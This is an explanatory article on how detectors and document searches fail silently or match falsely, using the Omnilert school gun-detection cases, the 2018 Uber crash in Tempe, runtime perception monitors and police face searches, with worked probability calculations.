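# Abstention and confident error in AI systems that act on sensor data or retrieved results

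## What a detector or search system can answer, and how each answer can be wrong

A detector is a program that takes in data from a sensor, such as a camera, and reports whether a certain kind of object is present. A search system takes in a question and reports which documents in a collection are relevant to it. Both are now parts of larger systems that act on their output, often before anyone has checked it. For example, a car's software brakes when its detector reports a pedestrian, and a customer-service chatbot answers from whatever policy document its search returns.

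A detector or search system can report something that is not there (a false match) or fail to report something that is (a silent miss). Either mistake is a confident error if the system gives no sign of doubt. Many authors use that term only for false matches, presumably because a match usually carries a score and a miss carries nothing. The wider sense suits systems that act, since a wrong output can make a car brake for nothing or fail to brake when it should. A system can also abstain by explicitly reporting that it cannot decide. The drawback is that a person or another system then has to take over.

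### From input to action

Detectors and search systems follow the same basic steps. The system takes an input, picks out candidates, and scores each one by how well the input fits it. It reports a match only when a score is above a threshold. The report then goes to the part of the system that acts on it, which may be a program, a machine or a person.

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, sells Gun Detect, software that examines footage from a school's existing surveillance cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the software assesses the likelihood of a threat, and the company's monitoring staff review any alert that meets a set threshold. The reviewers pass alerts on to school security staff, and school officials decide whether to bring in the police. Detectors of this general type are neural networks that mark out regions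 of a video frame and give each region a label and a score. A region that scores 0.9 for "gun" fits the detector's learned pattern better than one that scores 0.6, but this does not necessarily mean that nine out of ten such regions contain a gun.

For a document search, suppose that an employee asks a company chatbot how many weeks of parental leave she can take. The search program has already cut the company's documents into passages and turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts of similar meaning. It turns the question into a vector q in the same way and scores each passage d by the cosine of the angle between the two:

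score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score approaches 1 as the vectors come to point in the same direction. A language model then writes an answer from the highest-scoring passages, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model acts on the retrieved passages, and the employee acts on the model's answer.

Many document searches have no threshold and return, say, the five best passages, however poor the best one is. If a company has never written anything about parental leave, the program still returns five passages, perhaps about sick leave, and the language model never receives the result "nothing found". A camera detector, by contrast, sends nothing nearly all the time. A search without a threshold can still miss the right passage if it ranks sixth.

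### Five outcomes

In every system, the chain ends in one of five outcomes. The table lists them for a gun detector and for a document search that has a threshold.

| Outcome | What is really there | What the people watching for gun alerts receive | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | A gun, or a relevant passage | An alert with an image | The relevant passage |
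| False match | A harmless object, or only irrelevant passages | An alert with an image | An irrelevant passage in the same format |
| Correct null | No gun, or no relevant passage | No alert | An empty result |
| Silent miss | A gun, or a relevant passage, that the system does not report | No alert | An empty result |
| Abstention | Either | A notice that the system cannot decide | A notice that the search cannot decide |

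A detector or search system returns the same message when there is nothing to find (a correct null) and when it misses something that is there (a silent miss), so nobody downstream can treat the two differently. Correct and false matches also arrive in the same form, but a reviewer can check a match by looking at the image or reading the passage, whereas a null comes with nothing to check. An abstention is a separate message, so the part of the system that acts can have a separate rule for it.

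An absence of alerts does carry some information, and how much depends on the detector's recall. Recall is the share of things present that the system reports. Its companion, precision, is the share of reports that are right. With abstentions left aside:

precision = correct matches / (correct matches + false matches)

recall = correct matches / (correct matches + silent misses)

Take an invented example of 10,000 video clips, of which 10 show a gun. A detector flags 100 clips, and 9 of those show a gun. Its precision is 9% and its recall is 90%. A higher threshold would flag fewer clips, which usually raises precision and can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. Before the detector ran, the chance that any given clip showed a gun was 1 in 1,000. Among the 9,900 clips that it did not flag there is one gun, so silence has brought the chance down to 1 in 9,900. In general, if p is the chance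 of a gun beforehand, r the recall and f the share of harmless clips that the detector flags, then

P(gun | no alert) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If a bag covers the camera, the detector flags nothing, so r and f both fall to zero and the formula gives p. The chance is again 1 in 1,000, as it was without a detector, but the screen in the security office looks the same as it did when the camera was working.

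This is why "nothing found" and "could not look" should be separate outputs. Software can easily merge them. Suppose a search index doesn't respond in time, and code written to prevent crashes catches the error and returns an empty list. The language model receives the same empty list it would get from a complete search that found nothing, and it may tell the employee that the company has no parental leave policy. A system should treat "could not look" as one reason for abstaining and report the reason whenever it abstains, because the remedies differ. Someone can settle a doubtful image by looking at it, but a failed search has to be retried and a covered camera has to be uncovered.

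### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Engineers who build dependable computers made a similar distinction well before current AI systems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service, and classifies failures partly by whether the user gets a warning. A failure is signalled if a mechanism inside the system detects the loss of correct service and sends a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. False matches and silent misses are both unsignalled failures. An abstention is close to a signalled failure, or to what the paper calls a degraded mode of service, in which the system openly offers less than usual.

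Avižienis and colleagues list two ways the checking mechanism itself can go wrong. It can signal a loss of function that has not happened, or fail to signal one that has. A detector with an abstention output can therefore still fail without signalling it, and part of the problem moves to whatever mechanism decides when to abstain.

Two of the paper's terms are easy to confuse with detection terms. Its "false alarm" is a mistaken warning that the system has stopped working properly, not a mistaken report of a gun. Its "silent failure" is the delivery of no service at all, as when a computer in a network stops sending messages. A detector that misses a gun may otherwise be working normally and sending every other message on time. Designers sometimes want silent failure, because a computer that stops disrupts the rest of the network less than one that sends nonsense. But this works only if messages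 are regular and the other computers detect when they stop. A gun detector normally sends nothing, so a crashed one looks the same as one that has found nothing. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a short message that the detector sends every few seconds whether or not it has found anything. A heartbeat shows that the detector is still running, but it can't distinguish a correct null from a silent miss.

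### Omnilert at Antioch and Kenwood

Omnilert's gun detection has both missed a gun and reported one that wasn't there, although the company disputes that it malfunctioned in either case. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what it is there to do. They allow that a service can meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. By this standard, a detector can work as designed while the school's arrangement for learning about guns fails.

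On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a classmate, shot another student, Antonyous Henin, in the arm, and then killed himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun detection software, which gave no alert before the shots. Henin sued the company in May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, his complaint cites its marketing promise to detect firearms before anyone fired a shot.

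The school district and the company give different reasons why the software raised no alert. The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras for the software to identify the weapon, Musa reported for CNN. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible because of where the shooter and the gun were, and he denied that the software had failed to recognise it. A longer statement from the company, which WPLN News printed in full, adds that school officials had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. The company also understands that the student kept the gun hidden until the shooting.

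According to the district, the gun was in the picture but too small or unclear to produce a high enough score, which would make this a simple silent miss. According to the company, the gun never entered the picture. If so, the detector correctly found no gun in the picture but still missed the one in the cafeteria. Omnilert's best evidence is that the same camera later alerted on police officers' drawn guns. This shows that the camera and software were working, which rules out a crash, but it doesn't show where the shooter stood or how large his gun appeared in the frame. Both the district and the company have a stake in the answer, but footage from that camera could probably settle the matter.

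The school could have concluded from the absence of alerts only that no object in the pictures from a quarter of its cameras had scored above the threshold. If we generously assume that the detector catches 90% of the guns that come into view, and that a gun is equally likely to appear in front of any of the school's cameras, recall for the whole school is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%. With the earlier starting chance of 1 in 1,000, an absence of alerts would lower the chance of a gun to about 1 in 1,300, whereas someone relying on the 90% figure would have expected 1 in 9,900. If the company is right, the absence of alerts gave the school no information about the part of the cafeteria where the shooting began.

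If the company's account is right, an option to abstain would not have helped the detector, because the picture it received may not have been ambiguous. A useful warning would have been a permanent map in the security office showing which parts of the building no monitored camera could see. WPLN News reports that since the shooting, the district has put Omnilert on more cameras and added a second detection system in all its middle and high schools.

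On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software mistakenly reported a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside with friends after football practice and eating a packet of Doritos when the software flagged him. An Omnilert spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had verified it and forwarded it to the school system within seconds. Accounts of the cause still differ. The company blamed the light on the packet, while the state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, according to The Baltimore Banner.

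IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the students' complaint alleges the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent. If that were a probability, nine in ten alerts with the same rating should show a gun. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts staff had received since 2023 required alerting the police. This suggests that precision was low, but it doesn't measure precision, because an alert on an officer's real gun would need no call to the police. The figure also doesn't separate alerts by rating. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer for the students put the county's false alerts at 12 a day. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that would be one per camera about every two years. Real guns at schools are so rare that false alerts can far outnumber them even at this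 rate.

Omnilert deliberately accepts false alerts. It told WMAR-2 News that its software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The design favors recall over precision and relies on the human reviewers to filter out false alerts.

According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the Kenwood alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police arrived at 7:23. Officers with guns drawn handcuffed Allen and searched him.

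The cancellation did not keep the police away because it blocked only one of the two ways an alert could lead to a call. In the official procedure, safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and only a validated alert leads to a call. But the software also sent alerts to other people for their awareness, and the principal received this one on her phone. According to The Baltimore Banner, she followed the link in the text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that text only after the police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation, but no court has ruled on that claim.

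The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a summary of the case by an organisation representing the students, alleges that she sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert and that he forwarded it to the county police. Omnilert could mark the alert as cancelled in its own system and notify everyone who had received it, but neither step could change the screenshot. The safety office's records therefore showed a closed case while the precinct still had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of failure inconsistent, because different users of one system perceive its service differently.

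The school system responded with retraining and told administrators to take concerns to the central safety office. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also wants cancellations logged automatically in the police dispatch system and dispatchers required to check an alert's status before they send anyone. That proposal addresses the failure more directly. Training works only if each recipient remembers the procedure while looking at a picture of an apparent gun, whereas a status check at dispatch could have stopped the response even after the principal missed the text.

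## How objects and documents are missed without notice, and how a running system can notice

A detector processes sensor data in several steps and can lose an object at any of them. Each step receives only what the previous step passed on, so an object lost early has no score or label that the system could attach a warning to. The same is true of a document in a search. To notice a miss while running, a system needs other evidence that the object or document exists.

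### Where a detector loses an object

Sometimes the sensor doesn't register an object. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and distant objects send back few of them. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety design for autonomous racing cars, notes that radar can detect obstacles too distant to appear in the lidar data. Glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, and the US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility concerns this problem. The sensor is seldom the problem at short range. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) examined the labelled objects in a driving dataset from the company Lyft and found that more than 99.8% of the relevant ones contained more than two lidar points. Those with no points were completely hidden behind something else.

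An object that the sensor registers can still score below the threshold. Buerkle and colleagues ran PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, at five thresholds. They counted its errors for the 3,046 objects on the road within 36 metres ahead of the car and 8.5 metres to the side.

| Threshold | Silent misses | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
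| 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, every report is right, but the detector misses 18% of the objects. In one scene, raising the threshold by 0.1 made it miss a truck directly in front of the car. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 still left some objects undetected. Most of them were partly hidden, but one was a cyclist in plain view.

Duplicate removal can delete the box around an object even when that box scored well. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes around the same object, so a routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two pedestrians are walking side by side and their boxes overlap by 0.6, a routine with a limit of 0.5 deletes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate, even if it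 scored 0.85.

A tracker then links detections from successive frames into one moving object. It tolerates short gaps but eventually drops an object that the detector keeps missing. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Long runs of misses can happen because consecutive frames show the same vehicle in the same light, so whatever causes a miss in one frame often causes one in the next. If misses were independent, with a 10% chance in each frame, 14 in a row would practically never happen.

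Finally, the software that plans the car's movements may keep the car from responding to an object that is still in the system's data. It ignores objects that it predicts will stay out of the car's way, and it may delay braking in case the detection is false.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software, travelling at about the 45 mph speed limit with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber changed the software before it resumed testing on public roads, but the case is still useful because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline from the car's own data.

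| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
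| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software predicted an object's path from its label and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each time, it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road, and then either treated her as standing still or assumed she would follow the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a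 crosswalk.

The software did not treat the label "other", which meant an unknown object, as a reason for caution. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

When the software did recognise an emergency, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

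The lost tracking history probably mattered more than the delay. Under Uber's limits, the car could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as those limits allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, and by then its sensors had been detecting the pedestrian for more than three seconds.

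Two other safeguards failed. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever the car was driving itself. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before. NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one less than five months before the crash.

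According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's later software kept an object's previous positions when its label changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. This was Uber's own simulation of the crash that had prompted the changes, so it is weak evidence about other situations. Uber also said removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing its cars at no more than 25 mph.

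The label changes in the Tempe data were a possible warning. A real object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, so a separate check for such changes could have alerted the driver while there was still time to stop.

### Comparing sensors, readings and moments

Such a check is called a runtime monitor. It watches a detector in operation and warns when the detector's output may be unreliable. The most direct way to catch a miss is to compare the detector's output with data from another sensor.

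In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares a camera model's list of objects with a lidar model's. It considers only objects inside a safety zone, whose size depends on the car's speed and steering. The monitor raises a flag if the lists differ by more than a set amount in an object's class, distance or size. In a test in a German car park, the researchers put a box with a poster of a car in front of a Volkswagen. The camera model labelled the poster a truck, and the lidar model gave the box no label. The monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

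This was a demonstration, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. With only two models to compare, the monitor can detect that they disagree but not which is wrong. In this case neither was right, since there was a box in the road but no truck.

A monitor can also process the same sensor data in a different way from the detector. Buerkle and colleagues' monitor applies simple geometry to lidar points to find anything that rises from the road. Points that clearly belong to an obstacle always count. For ambiguous points, the monitor also uses two neural networks, one for lidar and one for camera images. These networks can add obstacles but can't remove the clear ones, so a mistake by either can't hide an obvious object. The monitor then compares the occupied areas with the detector's list of objects.

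On the Lyft data, the monitor by itself missed 4 of the 3,046 objects and reported 59 obstacles that weren't there, or 1.9% of its reports. With PointPillars set at a threshold of 0.5, adding the monitor cut silent misses from 90 to 4, catching about 96% of them. False matches rose from 9 to 62, mostly because of things like overhanging branches, spray from other cars and roadside plants. All four remaining objects were mostly hidden behind a closer car that the monitor had detected. The detector and the monitor's geometric check both rely on lidar, so neither can find an object that the lidar doesn't register.

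Comparing detections over time needs no additional sensor. If a detector reports a cyclist in one frame, nothing in the next and the cyclist again in the third, it probably missed her in the second. *Failing to Learn* (2017) treated such gaps as possible misses, along with disagreements between the two images from a stereo camera, and trained a classifier to pick out the real errors. This method can't catch a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame and both images, because the detections are then consistent.

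### Looking inside the detector

Some monitors look for signs of error in a detector's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) computed the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations in each channel of a lidar detector called CenterPoint. A small neural network then used these statistics from four successive frames to estimate the chance that the detector was missing at least one road user in the area ahead.

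The test of TRIM used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The detector had missed something in 918 of them. Given one frame with a miss and one without, TRIM gave the higher risk score to the frame with the miss about 70% of the time (an AUROC of 0.704, where guessing gives 0.5). A version that used single frames reached 0.686, so adding earlier frames helped only slightly.

To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, TRIM also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one. In this test set, that means about 870 correct warnings and 3,870 false ones. Only 18% of warnings would be correct, compared with the 15% of all frames that contain a miss. Catching only half of the frames with a miss lowers the false-alarm rate to 23.9%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as an alarm to use by itself.

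TRIM did at least beat the detector's own scores. The researchers tried treating a low top score in a frame as a sign that the detector had missed something, and this did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one object gets a high score even though the detector missed another.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes KGFP, a monitor meant to detect when an object detector has missed someone. It compares features from the detector, YOLOv8, with features from DINO, a vision foundation model (a large general-purpose model trained on broad data) that learned from unlabelled images. KGFP converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers. The researchers trained it so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector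 has found everyone in an image, and in different directions when it has missed someone. The signal is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which document searches also use to compare a question with a passage.

The test of KGFP used 2,693 photographs of people from COCO, a standard collection of labelled images, and a threshold intended to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 64.3% across all images, so it still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. These figures don't give KGFP's own detection rate, which is the share of images with missed people that it rejected. KGFP's AUROC was 0.929, much higher than TRIM's, although the two tests used different sensors, detectors and definitions of a miss.

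Methods that only detect unfamiliar images barely raised recall, to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The detector often misses people in ordinary photographs, so flagging unfamiliar images is a poor way to catch its misses. Unlike these methods, KGFP had the advantage of training on examples of the detector's misses.

KGFP was much less useful on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, recall among accepted images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion puts recall at about 85% on unfamiliar images too, which contradicts its own results.

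### Formal rules

A monitor can also check a detector's output against a written rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a system called FAME that turns safety requirements into formulas and then into small monitoring programs. One of their example formulas is:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⟹ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the stated time". The formula means that whenever an object is a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. Yang and Wang used a similar rule for their test, which required the detector to report any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

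The test ran the detector YOLOv4 in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones that had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs without any sign of it, and the monitor caught 29 of these, or 93.5%. In one of them, low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised a warning when he disappeared from the output without leaving the area. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

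In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor's rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. For the same reason, the rule could not catch a pedestrian whom the detector never found, and it would not have helped in Tempe, where the software never used the label "pedestrian".

Yang and Wang describe this as a gap in the rule and propose a further rule, that no real pedestrian may be labelled a statue. Engineers can check this rule in simulation, where they know which objects are real pedestrians. A monitor in a car on the road lacks this information, so it needs another source of evidence. It could use a second sensor, or a rule that ignores labels and makes the car slow down for any person-sized object moving towards its lane.

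The detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. More importantly, Yang and Wang defined failures using the same rule that the monitor checks. The result shows that the monitor usually catches the detector breaking that rule, but it doesn't show how many dangerous misses would break it.

If the true false-alarm rate is p per run, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the test gives an upper bound of about 3% with 95% confidence. Yang and Wang report 3.6% because they use a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious. Either way, the result is compatible with false alarms as often as once in about 30 runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a false alarm.

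Both the zero and the 3% bound apply only to runs like the ones tested, which had clear visibility and normal traffic. In rain or glare, a detector's confidence is more likely to fluctuate and set off the monitor unnecessarily.

The false-alarm rates of these monitors aren't directly comparable, because Buerkle and colleagues count false obstacles, TRIM counts frames, KGFP counts images and FAME counts whole runs. The unit matters in practice because, at a 5% false-alarm rate per image, a car that checks ten images a second would get a false warning every two seconds on average.

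### How a search loses a document

A document search has its own series of steps. Suppose the company does have a policy that answers the employee's question about parental leave. The policy may never have entered the index, in which case no rewording of the question will find it. It may be a scan with no readable text, the indexing program may have lacked permission to open the folder, or someone may have added the policy after the last index update.

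The program may also have split the policy badly. For example, the heading "Parental leave" may end up in one passage and "Employees with a year's service may take 16 weeks" in the next. The second passage then contains the answer but nothing to show that the 16 weeks are parental leave, so its vector may match the question poorly. Repeating the document's title and section heading at the start of each passage often helps.

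Different wording causes a similar problem. If the policy uses the phrase "family absence", a search for the exact words "parental leave" won't find it. A vector search is better at matching texts with similar meanings but can be worse at finding an exact form number or an unusual name. Many systems therefore run both kinds of search and combine the results. When only one search finds a passage, the disagreement can be a useful signal, like a disagreement between a camera and lidar.

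The search may also find the right passage but rank it just below the cut-off, or a filter may exclude it because someone filed it under the wrong country.

Finally, if a search fails because of a timeout or an expired password, the language model may receive an empty list instead of an error. Large indexes are often spread over several machines, and if one doesn't respond, the search may return only what the others found and still look complete.

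### Typed errors and test queries

The remedy for failed searches is a typed return, which states what kind of result it is as well as giving the passages. For the parental leave question, it might work like this:

| Return | Details sent with it | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with results | Five passages | Answer from them if they contain the answer |
| Complete, but empty | 12,400 passages searched, index updated last night | Say that it found no policy, and what it searched |
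| Partial | Three of four machines responded | Search again, or say that the search was incomplete |
| Failed, timed out | No passages searched | Search again, then say that it could not search |
| Failed, access denied | No passages searched | Send the employee to the HR department |

The software around the language model should enforce these responses where it can, since how the model handles poor or missing results is a separate problem. Sensor systems can use the same approach. The camera and lidar monitor in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) shows green when the two lists of objects agree, red when they disagree, and black when it has received no data. Without the black state, a disconnected sensor could be mistaken for agreement that the road is clear.

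A typed return doesn't show whether a search that finished and found nothing has missed something. To find out, the operator needs test queries with known answers. Staff choose, say, 200 passages from across the collection and write a question that each one answers. They run the questions regularly and count how often the search returns the right passage. If it does so for 180 of them, recall on the test is 90%. They should also include questions that the collection can't answer, to see how often the search wrongly returns something.

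These figures can be used to estimate how often an empty result is wrong. Suppose that half of employees' questions have an answer in the company's documents, that recall is 90%, and that the search returns something for 20% of the questions that have no answer. By the formula used earlier for guns, the chance that an answer exists when the search returns nothing is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The chatbot should therefore say that it found no policy rather than that none exists.

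When a test query fails, staff can work out where the passage was lost. They first check whether the document is in the index, then whether the passage makes sense by itself. If so, they can retrieve the top 1,000 results instead of the top five. If the passage ranks sixth, the cut-off is probably too strict, but if it ranks 800th, the problem is probably the wording or the way the document was split.

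Test queries tend to overstate how well a search works, because people who write a question while looking at a passage often borrow its words. Real questions from employees, matched to the right passages by someone who knows the documents, give a fairer estimate. A test set also can't reveal that a whole folder is missing from the index if none of its questions are about that folder.

The system can also run a few test queries every minute alongside real ones. If a query that should always find the holiday policy comes back empty, the system can treat other empty results as unreliable and report a fault. This can catch failures that a heartbeat misses, since a search program can keep sending heartbeats while its index is empty. A school could test its gun detector similarly by having staff carry a replica past each camera, provided that the building is empty and the police know about the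 test.

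## How confident wrong matches arise, and how they can be checked

A search can return a match even when the database doesn't contain the right answer, because it ranks the entries it has and one of them always comes first. Police face searches clearly show how this happens and the harm it can cause.

### Searching for someone who isn't in the database

An investigator wants to identify an unknown person in a photograph, often a frame from a surveillance camera. This photograph is called the probe, and the database of named photographs is called the gallery. A neural network turns each face into a vector. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that produce vectors of 512 numbers. The program then ranks the gallery photographs by the cosine between their vectors and the probe's, as a document search ranks passages.

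Bhatta and colleagues point out that a search always returns a top-ranked image for the probe. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) notes that if the gallery has no photograph of the person in the probe, any result must be a false match. The investigator can't know in advance whether the gallery includes a person seen on surveillance footage.

A similarity threshold allows a face search to return nothing. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings in police face searches, one for how many of the top matches to return and one for how similar a photograph must be to count as a match. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public test of face search software, has an "investigation" category with no threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face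 biometrics benchmark* reports that all searches in that category return a candidate. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, by the software developer Neurotechnology, explains that a human reviewer then has to find the right person among the candidates, or reject them all if the person isn't in the gallery.

People find it difficult to check the face matches that software returns. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, cite a test in which professional examiners compared a probe with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of over a million. The examiners were correct about 70% of the time. A later study found that more accurate software made the examiners' task harder, because the wrong candidates it returned looked more like the person in the probe.

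### What "85% match" means

A similarity score measures how alike two images are on a scale the developer chose. The developer could display a cosine of 0.4 as 40% or as 85%, and the ranking would be the same as long as higher cosines always got higher percentages. The percentage alone therefore doesn't give the probability that the two photographs show the same person.

To find that chance, an investigator needs three other numbers. Let p be the chance that the person is in the gallery, h the chance that the search reports the right person if so, and q the chance that it reports somebody if not. Leaving aside searches that report the wrong person when the right one is in the gallery,

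P(match is right) = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·q]

Suppose a face search finds the right person 90% of the time when that person is in the gallery. If the photograph is clear, the person has a 50% chance of being in the gallery, and the search returns a false match for 0.1% of people who aren't in it, then a match is right 99.9% of the time. If the photograph is blurred, the chance of being in the gallery is 10%, and the false match rate is 20%, then a match is right only a third of the time, even though both searches could display the same score.

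### The effect of database size

The chance of a false match also depends on how many photographs the program compares with the probe. Let f be the chance that one comparison between different people scores above the threshold. The chance that a comparison doesn't produce a false match is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of N comparisons does is (1 − f)^N, so

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nf)

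If f is one in a million and the gallery has a million entries, Nf is 1 and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. The program would therefore return a false match in most searches for people who aren't in the gallery. Lowering the chance to 1% would require an f of about one in 100 million. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the gallery held about 49 million photographs, according to Argueta and colleagues. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of that size would produce about 49 false matches on average.

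Comparisons in real galleries are not independent, because all N of them use the same probe. If blur or an odd angle makes the probe resemble one wrong person, it probably makes it resemble others too. If one probe in ten is poor and has an f of ten in a million, while the rest have an f of nearly zero, the average is still one in a million. But only about 10% of searches then produce any false match, and those searches produce about ten each. The formula therefore gives too high a figure for how many searches go wrong, and far too low a figure for the risk with a poor photograph.

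Galleries also contain siblings, twins and several photographs of the same person. Bhatta and colleagues mention a NIST evaluation with 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. A photograph of the suspect's brother adds much more risk of a wrong match than a second photograph of a man who doesn't resemble the probe. Most of the risk comes from people in the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Argueta and colleagues report that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

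### Identification error rates

Since the formula is only a rough guide, testers measure errors directly by searching for people who they know are or aren't in the gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses two rates, where T is the threshold and R is the number of candidates that a reviewer examines:

- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.
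- The false negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person among the top R candidates at or above the threshold.

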